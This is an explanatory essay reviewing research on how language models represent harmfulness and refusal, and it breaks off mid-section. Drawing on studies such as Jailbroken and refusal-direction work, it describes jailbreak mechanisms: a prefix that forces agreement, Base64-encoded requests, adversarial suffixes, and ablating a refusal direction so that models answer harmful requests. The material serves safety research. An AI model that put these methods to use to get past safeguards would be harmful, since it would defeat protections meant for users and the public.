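# What harmfulness and refusal look like inside language models, and what this shows about why jailbreaks work

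## Jailbreaks, the two proposed causes, and how activations are read

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers first pretrain a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime or a weapon. Users have been posting ways around those refusals since ChatGPT first came out, and developers have been patching them for about as long.

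One way to explain why jailbreaks work is to observe a model's inputs and outputs and infer what went wrong in training. The other is interpretability, the study of the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in 13 open chat models to one direction in those numbers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then reported that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If both are right, a jailbreak could succeed by disguising the harm, or by suppressing only the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

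### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known diagnosis based on models' behaviour comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). It covers a narrow setting in which an attacker has a prompt asking for something the developer trained the model to avoid, and submits an altered version, hoping to get an on-topic answer to the original. The attacker works through the chat window and cannot see the model's weights or change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The researchers read the responses themselves and labelled each one a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer, or unclear. They did not grade the quality of the harmful answers, though they remark that the answers often looked accurate.

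The first of their two causes is competing objectives, in which another trained goal, such as following instructions or continuing text fluently, overrides safety. Suppose a user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful agreement and then makes a harmful request. The model follows the instruction about the opening because it looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Hardly any pretraining text agrees cheerfully and then refuses, so the goal of continuing text fluently leads the model to give the harmful answer.

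Wei and colleagues tested this attack on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, the adversarial testing that developers do before release. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 22% of them, compared with 3% when they sent the request alone. When they replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%. That is a difference of seven successes to two, which is weak evidence, and Claude v1.3 refused every time under both versions. A second comparison gave a clearer result. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on a quarter of the prompts with GPT-4, while the opposite instructions worked on none.

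Mismatched generalization happens when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Such inputs exist because pretraining data is far larger and more varied than safety data. The researchers' main example is Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters and digits that most people cannot read. Large models learn Base64 well enough in pretraining to follow requests written in it, while safety training probably includes no such unnatural text. When both the request and the answer were encoded, the attack worked on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. GPT-4's greater capability exposed it to this attack, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests and gave unclear responses 91% of the time.

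The researchers' leading example of one cause partly relies on the mechanism behind the other. When they encoded only the request and let the model answer in ordinary text, the success rate dropped to 9% for GPT-4 and zero for Claude v1.3. They infer that the first words of the model's answer influence whether it refuses, which the cheerful agreement also exploits. Their strongest attacks deliberately combined both mechanisms, and the best succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4. For every one of the 32 prompts, at least one attack in their collection worked on each model. On a further 317 prompts, which they did not look at until they had finished collecting data, at least one attack worked on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3.

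Wei and colleagues also argue that making models bigger would not fix either problem. They point out that the training objective of InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 is based, includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model and a term for fit to the pretraining text, so the trade-off between safety and fluency is part of the objective. Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, since safety training has to cover each new capability. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

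People still use this two-cause diagnosis. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, sorts jailbreaks into these two types. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the diagnosis a "prominent hypothesis" and adding that the reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood. That caution is fair, since GPT-4 and Claude were closed models and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. They suggested that others find out whether the results of safety training have a mechanistic interpretation, which requires access to a model's internals.

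### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a residual stream that every layer reads from and adds to. In outline, one layer does this:

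new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens' streams, and in chat models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) works on one token at a time. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, and it repeats this process to generate the answer one token at a time.

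Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. It is therefore reasonable to look for a concept as a direction in the stream, and to expect that pushing the stream along that direction will affect later layers.

Chat software wraps each request in a template that the user doesn't see. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and one or more markers after it to close that turn and begin the assistant's. The markers after the request are called the post-instruction tokens, and the final token of the request itself is called the last instruction token. Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so the activations at both positions can hold information about the whole request.

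The post-instruction tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between two requests' activations there must come, through attention, from the text before them. The last instruction token is whatever the user typed last, perhaps a question mark, and its activation partly reflects that. Researchers average over many prompts, which should remove most of this effect. Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal at the post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared both positions and located harmfulness mainly at the last instruction token.

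### Directions, projection, steering and ablation

The usual way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one token position and one layer, and average each set. Call the harmful average μ₁ and the harmless average μ₀. Then

r = μ₁ − μ₀

points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction r̂, which has length 1. At the last instruction token, r is the harmfulness direction. At the post-instruction tokens it is the refusal direction, the one whose removal stops refusal and whose addition causes it.

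To get a reading for a new activation x, take its projection onto the unit direction, written with a dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

s = x · r̂

Steering adds some multiple α of the direction to the activation, and ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

steering: x′ = x + αr

ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with a harmful average of (4, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The difference r is (3, 0), its length is 3, and r̂ is (1, 0). The second coordinate is the same in both averages, so it does not contribute to r. If a new prompt produces the activation (3.5, 2), its projection is 3.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.5. This is high, since the harmless average projects to 1 and the harmful average to 4. Ablation gives (3.5, 2) − 3.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 2). It leaves the second coordinate unchanged, which here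 stands for everything else the model has computed about the prompt. Steering the harmless average with α = 1 gives (1, 1) + (3, 0) = (4, 1), which is the harmful average.

Ablation left a reading of 0, while the ordinary harmless prompt has a reading of 1. Ablation deletes the component instead of setting it to a typical harmless value, so it can produce an activation that no real prompt would.

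Papers also take readings in different ways, so their readings are not on one scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses r itself in the projection instead of the unit direction. This multiplies every reading by the length of r and would turn 3.5 into 10.5. Zhao and colleagues instead take the cosine similarity between an activation and each of the two averages, and subtract one from the other. For (3.5, 2), the cosine similarity is about 0.963 with the harmful average and 0.965 with the harmless one, which is nearly a tie, whereas the projection fairly clearly marked the activation as harmful. A toy example with two numbers exaggerates the problem.

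A more serious problem is that a well-behaved chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. If a researcher builds a direction by subtracting activations on such prompts, the result could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Correlational and causal evidence

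Some methods only observe activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. Clustering finds which group of known prompts has activations closest to a new one. Both can show that information about a property is present at some point in the model, but not that the model uses it. A probe for harmfulness might do well by detecting a blunt tone if the harmful prompts in its training set happened to be blunter. Even a probe that detects harmfulness itself may be reading information that plays no part in the model's answer.

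Causal methods change a model's activations and measure the effect on its output. If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction is sufficient to produce refusal under those conditions. If ablating it stops the model refusing harmful requests, refusal depended on it. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but warn against treating it as an explanation. Adding a direction may change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction found on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

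A third causal method, activation patching, replaces activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the standard advice on it. To study a jailbreak, a researcher would save the activations from a plain harmful request that the model refuses, then substitute some of them for the corresponding activations while the model processes the jailbroken version. If the model refuses again, those activations were sufficient to restore the refusal. Patching in the other direction, from the jailbroken run into the refused one, tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the refusal.

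Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two components can each trigger a refusal alone, corrupting one of them in the refused run changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal. A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the corrupted component was irrelevant. Restoring either one in the jailbroken run would bring the refusal back. If refusal needs both components, corrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A swap also tests only what differs between the two prompts. Jailbreak prompts tend to be longer than the plain request and written in another style, so a swap can carry over length and style along with the signal the researcher wants to study.

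### Four combinations, and a first guess

Any prompt has two readings, one along the harmfulness direction and one along the refusal direction. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A harmful request that the model refuses |
| Low | Low | A harmless request that the model answers |
| High | Low | A harmful request that the model answers although its harmfulness registers |
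| Low | High | Over-refusal: a harmless request that the model refuses, such as how to kill the lights in a room |

A dissociation occurs when the two readings disagree, as in the last two rows. High and low are matters of degree. Zhao and colleagues put the dividing line at zero, but acknowledge that the groups probably overlap and that the true line may lie elsewhere. The row with two low readings includes both innocent questions and harmful requests disguised so well that nothing inside the model registers the harm.

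A first guess, therefore, is that the two proposed causes would produce different readings. Under competing objectives, safety training covers the request, so the model should register its harmfulness, but some other goal overrides the refusal. The harmfulness reading should then be high and the refusal reading low. Under mismatched generalization, the input falls outside what safety training covered, so the model should register neither the harm nor the need to refuse, and both readings should be low.

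The mapping is an inference from Wei and colleagues' diagnosis. They measured only behaviour and made no prediction about activations. *HARC* (2026), a paper on linking the harmfulness and refusal directions more tightly, hypothesises that certain successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present, which fits the half about competing objectives. The half about mismatched generalization is less certain, because a model may learn what harm looks like from pretraining alone. A disguised request could then register as harmful even though safety training never taught the model to refuse it.

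## The direction that controls refusal, and whether there is only one

A measurement along the refusal direction is meaningful only if the model has such a direction. The main evidence that models have one comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Later researchers have found many more vectors that control refusal, and some doubt that "refusal" is the right name for any of them.

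### Choosing one vector out of hundreds

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful prompts from four existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for every post-instruction token, then tested each vector on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless prompts. They looked for one that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests when ablated, made it refuse harmless requests when added, and otherwise changed its behaviour as little as possible.

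The researchers picked the vector for its effect on refusal, so they had to test it on prompts that had played no part in the choice. They ablated the direction at every layer and every token on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection for testing jailbreaks. This is a heavy intervention because it also erases anything that later layers would have added along the direction. For the opposite test, they added the vector on 100 harmless Alpaca requests, but only at the layer it came from.

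Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablation made them refuse less often and give harmful answers. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless requests too. With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

They checked each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which catches refusals but misses answers that drop the apology and then ramble. They also scored each answer with Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. They showed that permanently editing a model's weights can have the same effect as the ablation.

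### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, because ablating it largely stops refusals, and sufficient, because adding it causes them. Other directions could also meet both criteria. Suppose a model first registers that a request is harmful and then, a few layers later, sets off a refusal. Ablating the direction for either step would stop the refusal, and adding the direction for the earlier step could also set off the later one, so both directions could be necessary and sufficient.

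How much refusal depended on the direction also varied with the system prompt. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% with the direction removed, compared with 7% to 10% before. With the direction removed from three Llama 2 models, they gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% when Arditi and colleagues kept the default system prompt, and to 61% to 80% when they left it out. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further checks suggested that its content alone doesn't explain the gap. HarmBench counts harmful answers, so the remaining replies could be refusals or just useless. Still, Llama 2 seems to have some way of refusing that works without the direction.

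### What else changed

To check whether removing the direction stops refusals by damaging the model in general, Arditi and colleagues ran four standard tests before and after removing it: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (maths word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods). For the largest model in each family, scores on the first three changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

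TruthfulQA was the exception, with accuracy falling by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of those models. The researchers point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards lowered the same score. On this account, some of what looks like truthfulness on the test is reluctance to repeat disreputable claims. Alternatively, the difference-in-means vector may capture more than refusal, so removing it affects other behavior too.

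Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what the vector does, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, or have no simple meaning at all. This caveat matters for jailbreaks because Zhao and colleagues later found a separate harmfulness direction at a different token. Arditi and colleagues also call their result an existence proof, and they don't claim that their extraction method is the best one or that the result extends to larger and proprietary models.

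### Cones of refusal directions

If the 2024 vector is one of many that would work, a wider search should find others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran such a search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method used to train the models, instead of averaging activations. The search favoured vectors that caused refusals when added and stopped refusals when ablated, and it penalised vectors that changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

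The new directions controlled refusal at least about as well as the difference-in-means directions and had milder side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy from 61.1% to 52.8%, while removing the new one lowered it to 56.7%. Across seven models, the new directions reduced this accuracy loss by 40% on average, though on Qwen 2.5 3B the loss was almost the same with either direction. Some of the loss therefore probably came from the way researchers estimated the direction. Some of it remained in every model, which fits with the suggestion that TruthfulQA overlaps with refusal.

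They then asked whether whole regions of activation space control refusal. Take a few directions at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and combine them using only positive or zero weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The resulting set is a cone. A refusal cone is one in which every direction controls refusal. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it, but (−0.6, 0.8) does not, since it points backwards along b₁ and could weaken refusal along that axis.

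To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was smaller in the larger models, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

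Finding orthogonal directions that each control refusal proves little on its own, because they could all lean towards a single underlying direction. Suppose b₁ and b₂ each lie 45 degrees from one true refusal direction, on opposite sides. They are at right angles to each other, yet adding either one adds some of the true direction, and ablating either one removes half of it. This explanation is less plausible for cones with more dimensions. If five orthogonal directions lean equally towards one underlying direction, ablating any one of them removes only a fifth of it, and it's hard to see why that would reliably stop refusals.

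Wollschläger and colleagues also compared two ways of making several attempts at the same request with Gemma 2 2B. One used several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective for each prompt. The other used a single direction and relied on random variation in the model's answers to make the attempts differ. With few attempts, using several directions worked better, which suggests that they affect refusal in somewhat different ways. With more attempts, random variation dominated the outcome.

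### Orthogonal directions that still affect each other

The right-angle condition has a second weakness, and this one Wollschläger and colleagues measured. If r and v are orthogonal, removing v from an activation leaves the projection onto r exactly as it was:

r · (x − (x · v̂) v̂) = r · x, because r · v̂ = 0

But this holds only at the moment of removal. Later layers take the changed activation as input and may then write less along r than they would have. To check, the researchers used their search to find a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means one. They ablated each in turn on 128 harmful prompts and tracked the other at the last token through all the layers. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

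They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. With this requirement added to the search, they still found several refusal directions in each model, all independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last, but all of them stopped refusals much more often than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers gave no such improvement.

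A search by gradient descent can find vectors that change a model's output even though the model doesn't use them on ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this worry with adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker appends to a request. Arditi and colleagues had found that such suffixes suppressed their own direction in one small model. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these succeeded on 36% of harmful prompts, about as often as ablating that direction did. This shows that text in the prompt can suppress the direction, but it isn't evidence that ordinary jailbreaks do so, since the researchers built the suffixes for that purpose.

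They also acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. This may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more, and they can't rule out other regions that also control refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of this work studied refusals of harmful requests. Models decline other things too, such as a request to transcribe a recording they can't hear or a question that leaves out information needed to answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and the over-refusal of harmless questions that sound alarming. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, can't be settled,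 exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person.

They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 it should answer. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were nearly orthogonal, at −0.06. These differences aren't just noise from using so few prompts, because fresh sets of 32 prompts from the same kind gave directions with an average similarity of at least 0.95.

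A similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is still a lot of overlap, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity very close to zero. The directions also fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for the four other kinds, and the groups did not simply follow which dataset the prompts came from.

**Steering along each direction.** Joad and colleagues then added each direction in turn and counted refusals on 100 prompts a model should decline and 100 harmless ones. The table shows results for five of the directions in Gemma at three steering strengths. Each cell gives the percentage of should-decline prompts the model refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

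| Direction built from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Hate speech | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Joad and colleagues' main claim is that all 11 directions give nearly the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing everything else. This is true at the highest strength but uninformative, because the model refuses almost every prompt whichever direction the researchers use. The middle strengths are better evidence, because there the directions differ in how fast they take effect but seem to produce similar pairs of refusal rates. The crime direction at strength 30 makes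 the model refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the others, and the treat-the-model-as-a-person direction reaches 100% and 66% at twice the strength. Joad and colleagues describe this as one control knob that any of the directions can turn.

There are some reasons for caution. Steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests left it refusing about half of each group, the same as before steering. The baselines are also puzzling, because Joad and colleagues built the test set so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each group, yet one detailed table shows unsteered Llama refusing 44% of the should-decline prompts and 26% of the harmless ones. The similarity between directions at a given strength probably still holds, but the exact rates are uncertain.

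Steering along different directions did change the reasons the models gave for refusing. For each direction, the researchers had a language model sort 25 steered refusals by the reason given. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person led it to cite its own limitations every time, even when the request was harmful. Several safety directions led it to cite harm or illegality every time. In the other two models, the reasons matched the directions much less closely. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Llama gave safety reasons more often than any other kind.

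Ablating the directions gave a different result. In Gemma, ablating the direction for refusing to help with crimes stopped 14% of refusals across a pool of all the kinds, and ablating any other direction stopped at most 4%. The figures ranged from 14% to 39% in Llama and from 1% to over 70% in Qwen. So nearly any of the directions is enough to cause refusals, but few are needed for refusals in general.

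We would expect this result if a model has several routes to a refusal, because closing one leaves the others open. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of case, where several components can each trigger a behaviour alone. The result could also reflect how the researchers estimated the directions. They used the same layer and token position for every kind of refusal in a given model, which may have suited some kinds better than others.

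Joad and colleagues argue that there is also a large shared component, because a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped between 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In their appendix, however, directions built from an even sample of the 11 kinds stopped only 35% to 46% of refusals, averaged over five random draws. The 70% to 87% figures match the best result for each model among several ways of choosing the prompts. A shared component is still the most likely explanation for these higher figures, but how much of refusal it accounts for depends heavily on which prompts go into the average.

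The clearest evidence for separate routes comes from ablating one direction that the researchers had derived from safety refusals. Among prompts that Gemma had refused before the ablation, it still refused between 0% and 15% in each of the seven safety-related kinds, but 34% to 45% in each of the other four. For example, the model may still tell a user that it has no body after it has lost the ability to refuse to help with a crime.

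Different vectors can have similar effects outside refusal as well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all of them changed behaviour in the intended way on average. They also had the opposite effect on many individual samples. A result that holds on average over 100 prompts may therefore not hold for a particular one, which matters when using a refusal reading to explain a single jailbreak.

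### Harm features and refusal features

A single direction may be a blend of several things, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for taking blends apart. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large learned dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, with nearly all the a's equal to zero

Each feature has its own direction d, and the number a measures how strongly that feature is active. Researchers hope that individual features are easier to interpret than whole activations. They often label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

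Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction and kept those that most influenced whether an answer began with "I", as in "I cannot help". Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama came up in every category, and they call these refusal features. They use the name harm features for those specific to one or a few categories.

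They chose the labels because suppressing the common features led to harmful answers far more often than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category that the specific ones came from. They also tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features, as would happen if a word such as "bomb" activated a harm feature that then set off a refusal. Suppressing the harm features reduced the refusal features at the post-instruction tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed a much larger random set. The probability that the answer would open with "I" also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, while the random sets lowered it by 0.06 or less.

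This is good evidence that one group of features sits upstream of the other, but weaker evidence that the upstream group represents harm. Yeo and colleagues identified harm features by whether they were specific to certain categories, and chose not to rely on written descriptions of what activates each feature because these can be unreliable. They also looked only at features close to the refusal direction, so they would have missed a harm signal that points in a very different direction. They acknowledge this limitation, and note that their autoencoders came from base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. They suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which is a stronger change than switching them off and may produce activations that no real prompt would.

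They also collected successful jailbreaks in which someone had rewritten a harmful request to look innocent, and had GPT-4o turn them back into plainly harmful requests. Where the model refused the plain version, they compared feature activity between the two. The refusal features were 73% weaker in the innocent-looking version in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. For rewritten requests that had failed as jailbreaks, the same features were only 18% weaker in Gemma and 10% weaker in Llama.

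In successful jailbreaks, the harm features were 49% weaker in Gemma but only 10% weaker in Llama. Llama's result is consistent with a model that registers the harm but fails to refuse, while in Gemma the rewriting seems to have hidden much of the harm as well. Yeo and colleagues found that the large differences came mainly from the final chat tokens, so some of Gemma's "harm" features may be part of the refusal response. The contrast suggests that the same type of attack can work in different ways on different models, though two models are limited evidence.

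Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, and interpreted the results as showing a core of shared refusal features plus a long tail of features for particular topics and styles. Steering with the average direction of ten refusal-related features increased refusals about as much as steering with the difference-in-means directions. Ten random features had a much weaker effect. To measure the shared core, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones for each of the 11 kinds. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists.

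That overlap may be weak evidence of a shared core, because a list of 1,000 features is very long. A sparse autoencoder activates only a small fraction of its features on any one token, so many features on each list may barely distinguish the two groups. The steering result with ten features is more persuasive.

### One vector that steers four tasks

These studies all assume that a direction corresponds to something, even if they disagree about what. The general version of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the claims, often made alongside the hypothesis, that a concept's strength corresponds to how far an activation extends along the concept's direction and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

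For the first claim, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, adding α₂v steers it towards a different task, and so on. The direction never changes, so the vector's length determines which behaviour the model produces. If a direction had one meaning and its length set the intensity, a longer vector would give more of the same behaviour.

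For the second claim, he found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated one. In the toy example of ablation and steering, adding vectors moved an activation from the harmless average towards the harmful one. That arithmetic always describes the activation correctly, but later layers don't necessarily respond in proportion to the change.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. He searched for vectors with these strange properties, and a difference-in-means vector, which comes from real activations, might not have them. Hewitt disagrees that difference-in-means vectors are more natural, arguing that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. He says that vectors found by gradient descent steer better with fewer side effects, which agrees with what Wollschläger and colleagues found for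 refusal. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely, and grants that a workable definition may exist.

I think his result limits what one can assume, which fits his own view that some directions may be truly linear. It is not evidence that the refusal direction changes meaning at different strengths. Tests by Joad and colleagues suggest that it doesn't, since Gemma's refusals rose fairly steadily as they increased the strength. Wollschläger and colleagues made steady scaling part of their definition of a refusal direction.

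Hewitt's vectors show that one successful test isn't enough to justify a vector's name. If a vector causes refusals at one strength, researchers know only what it does at that strength in the contexts they tried. They don't know that a small amount of it represents mild reluctance, or that a prompt with twice the reading is twice as close to a refusal. The same applies to "harmfulness" or any other label. Hewitt's experiments tested steering, so they don't show that readings are misleading, but the interpretation of a reading depends mostly on steering results.

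### How much of the single direction survives

In every model these researchers tested, changing activations along one or a few directions, in a space of thousands of dimensions, was enough to switch much of the refusal behaviour on or off while leaving most other abilities intact. These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and most of the follow-up work used models of 14 billion or fewer.

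The claim that this direction is the model's single representation of refusal has held up much less well. Vectors derived from different prompts or methods point in different directions and still cause refusals, some of them independently. Other work on small models finds that the refusal decision is spread over many dimensions. A low refusal reading on a jailbreak prompt therefore means only that the prompt produces little activity along one vector, and the model may still have refusal-related activity elsewhere. What we can conclude from a reading also depends on the prompts, layer and token used to compute the vector.

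## Harmfulness represented apart from refusal

A low refusal reading doesn't show whether a model failed to represent the harm in a request or represented it and answered anyway. To separate the two cases, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised July 2026) collected harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Arditi and colleagues' prompts mostly lacked both kinds.

Others had suspected before Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zou and colleagues argued in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that a chat model's activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after a jailbreak had made it comply. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that models could tell harmful queries from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and that adding one mainly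 pushed activations towards refusal, even for harmless queries. Zhao and colleagues added a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction, a token at which to look for it, and an experiment in which the two directions have opposite effects.

### Removing the markers after the request

Zhao and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with and without the post-instruction tokens, the template markers that follow the request. Without the markers, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B. The requests were the same in both conditions, so some refusals must depend on what the model computes at the markers.

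The models still refused most of the requests they had refused with the markers, so they can also form a refusal without them. Losing a refusal also didn't always lead to harmful help. When Llama 2 stopped refusing to write a tutorial on tricking people into doing things against their will, it wrote about stage magicians. The markers also signal the start of the model's turn, and without them it may treat the request as text to continue. The experiment therefore gave the researchers a reason to compare the two positions, but it can't show what the model represents at either one.

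### Which group an exception joins

The researchers sorted requests without jailbreak wording into four groups. Two were the ordinary cases, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The harmful requests that the model answered came largely from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of risky request, because the models refused almost everything in the other two collections. The harmless requests that the model refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

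They then averaged the activations of each ordinary group at every layer, which gives two centres, and measured which centre each exception was closer to. For an activation h at one layer, the score is

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. If a token carries information about harm, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. If the token carries information about refusal, the signs should be reversed. Zhao and colleagues found the harm pattern at one token position and the refusal pattern at the other.

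| Exception | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the post-instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

They also checked every position from two tokens before the end of the request to the last marker, averaging the scores over layers 9 to 20. Only the scores at the last instruction token sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in all three models.

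The choice of prompts may have contributed a little to this result. The accepted harmless group included XSTest questions, so a refused XSTest question could be close to that group simply because it is written in the same style. But style doesn't explain why the same question is closer to the other group a few tokens later, so the difference between the two positions is better evidence than either position alone.

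### One score for each signal

To give each prompt a single number for harmfulness and another for refusal, Zhao and colleagues averaged this score over all L layers:

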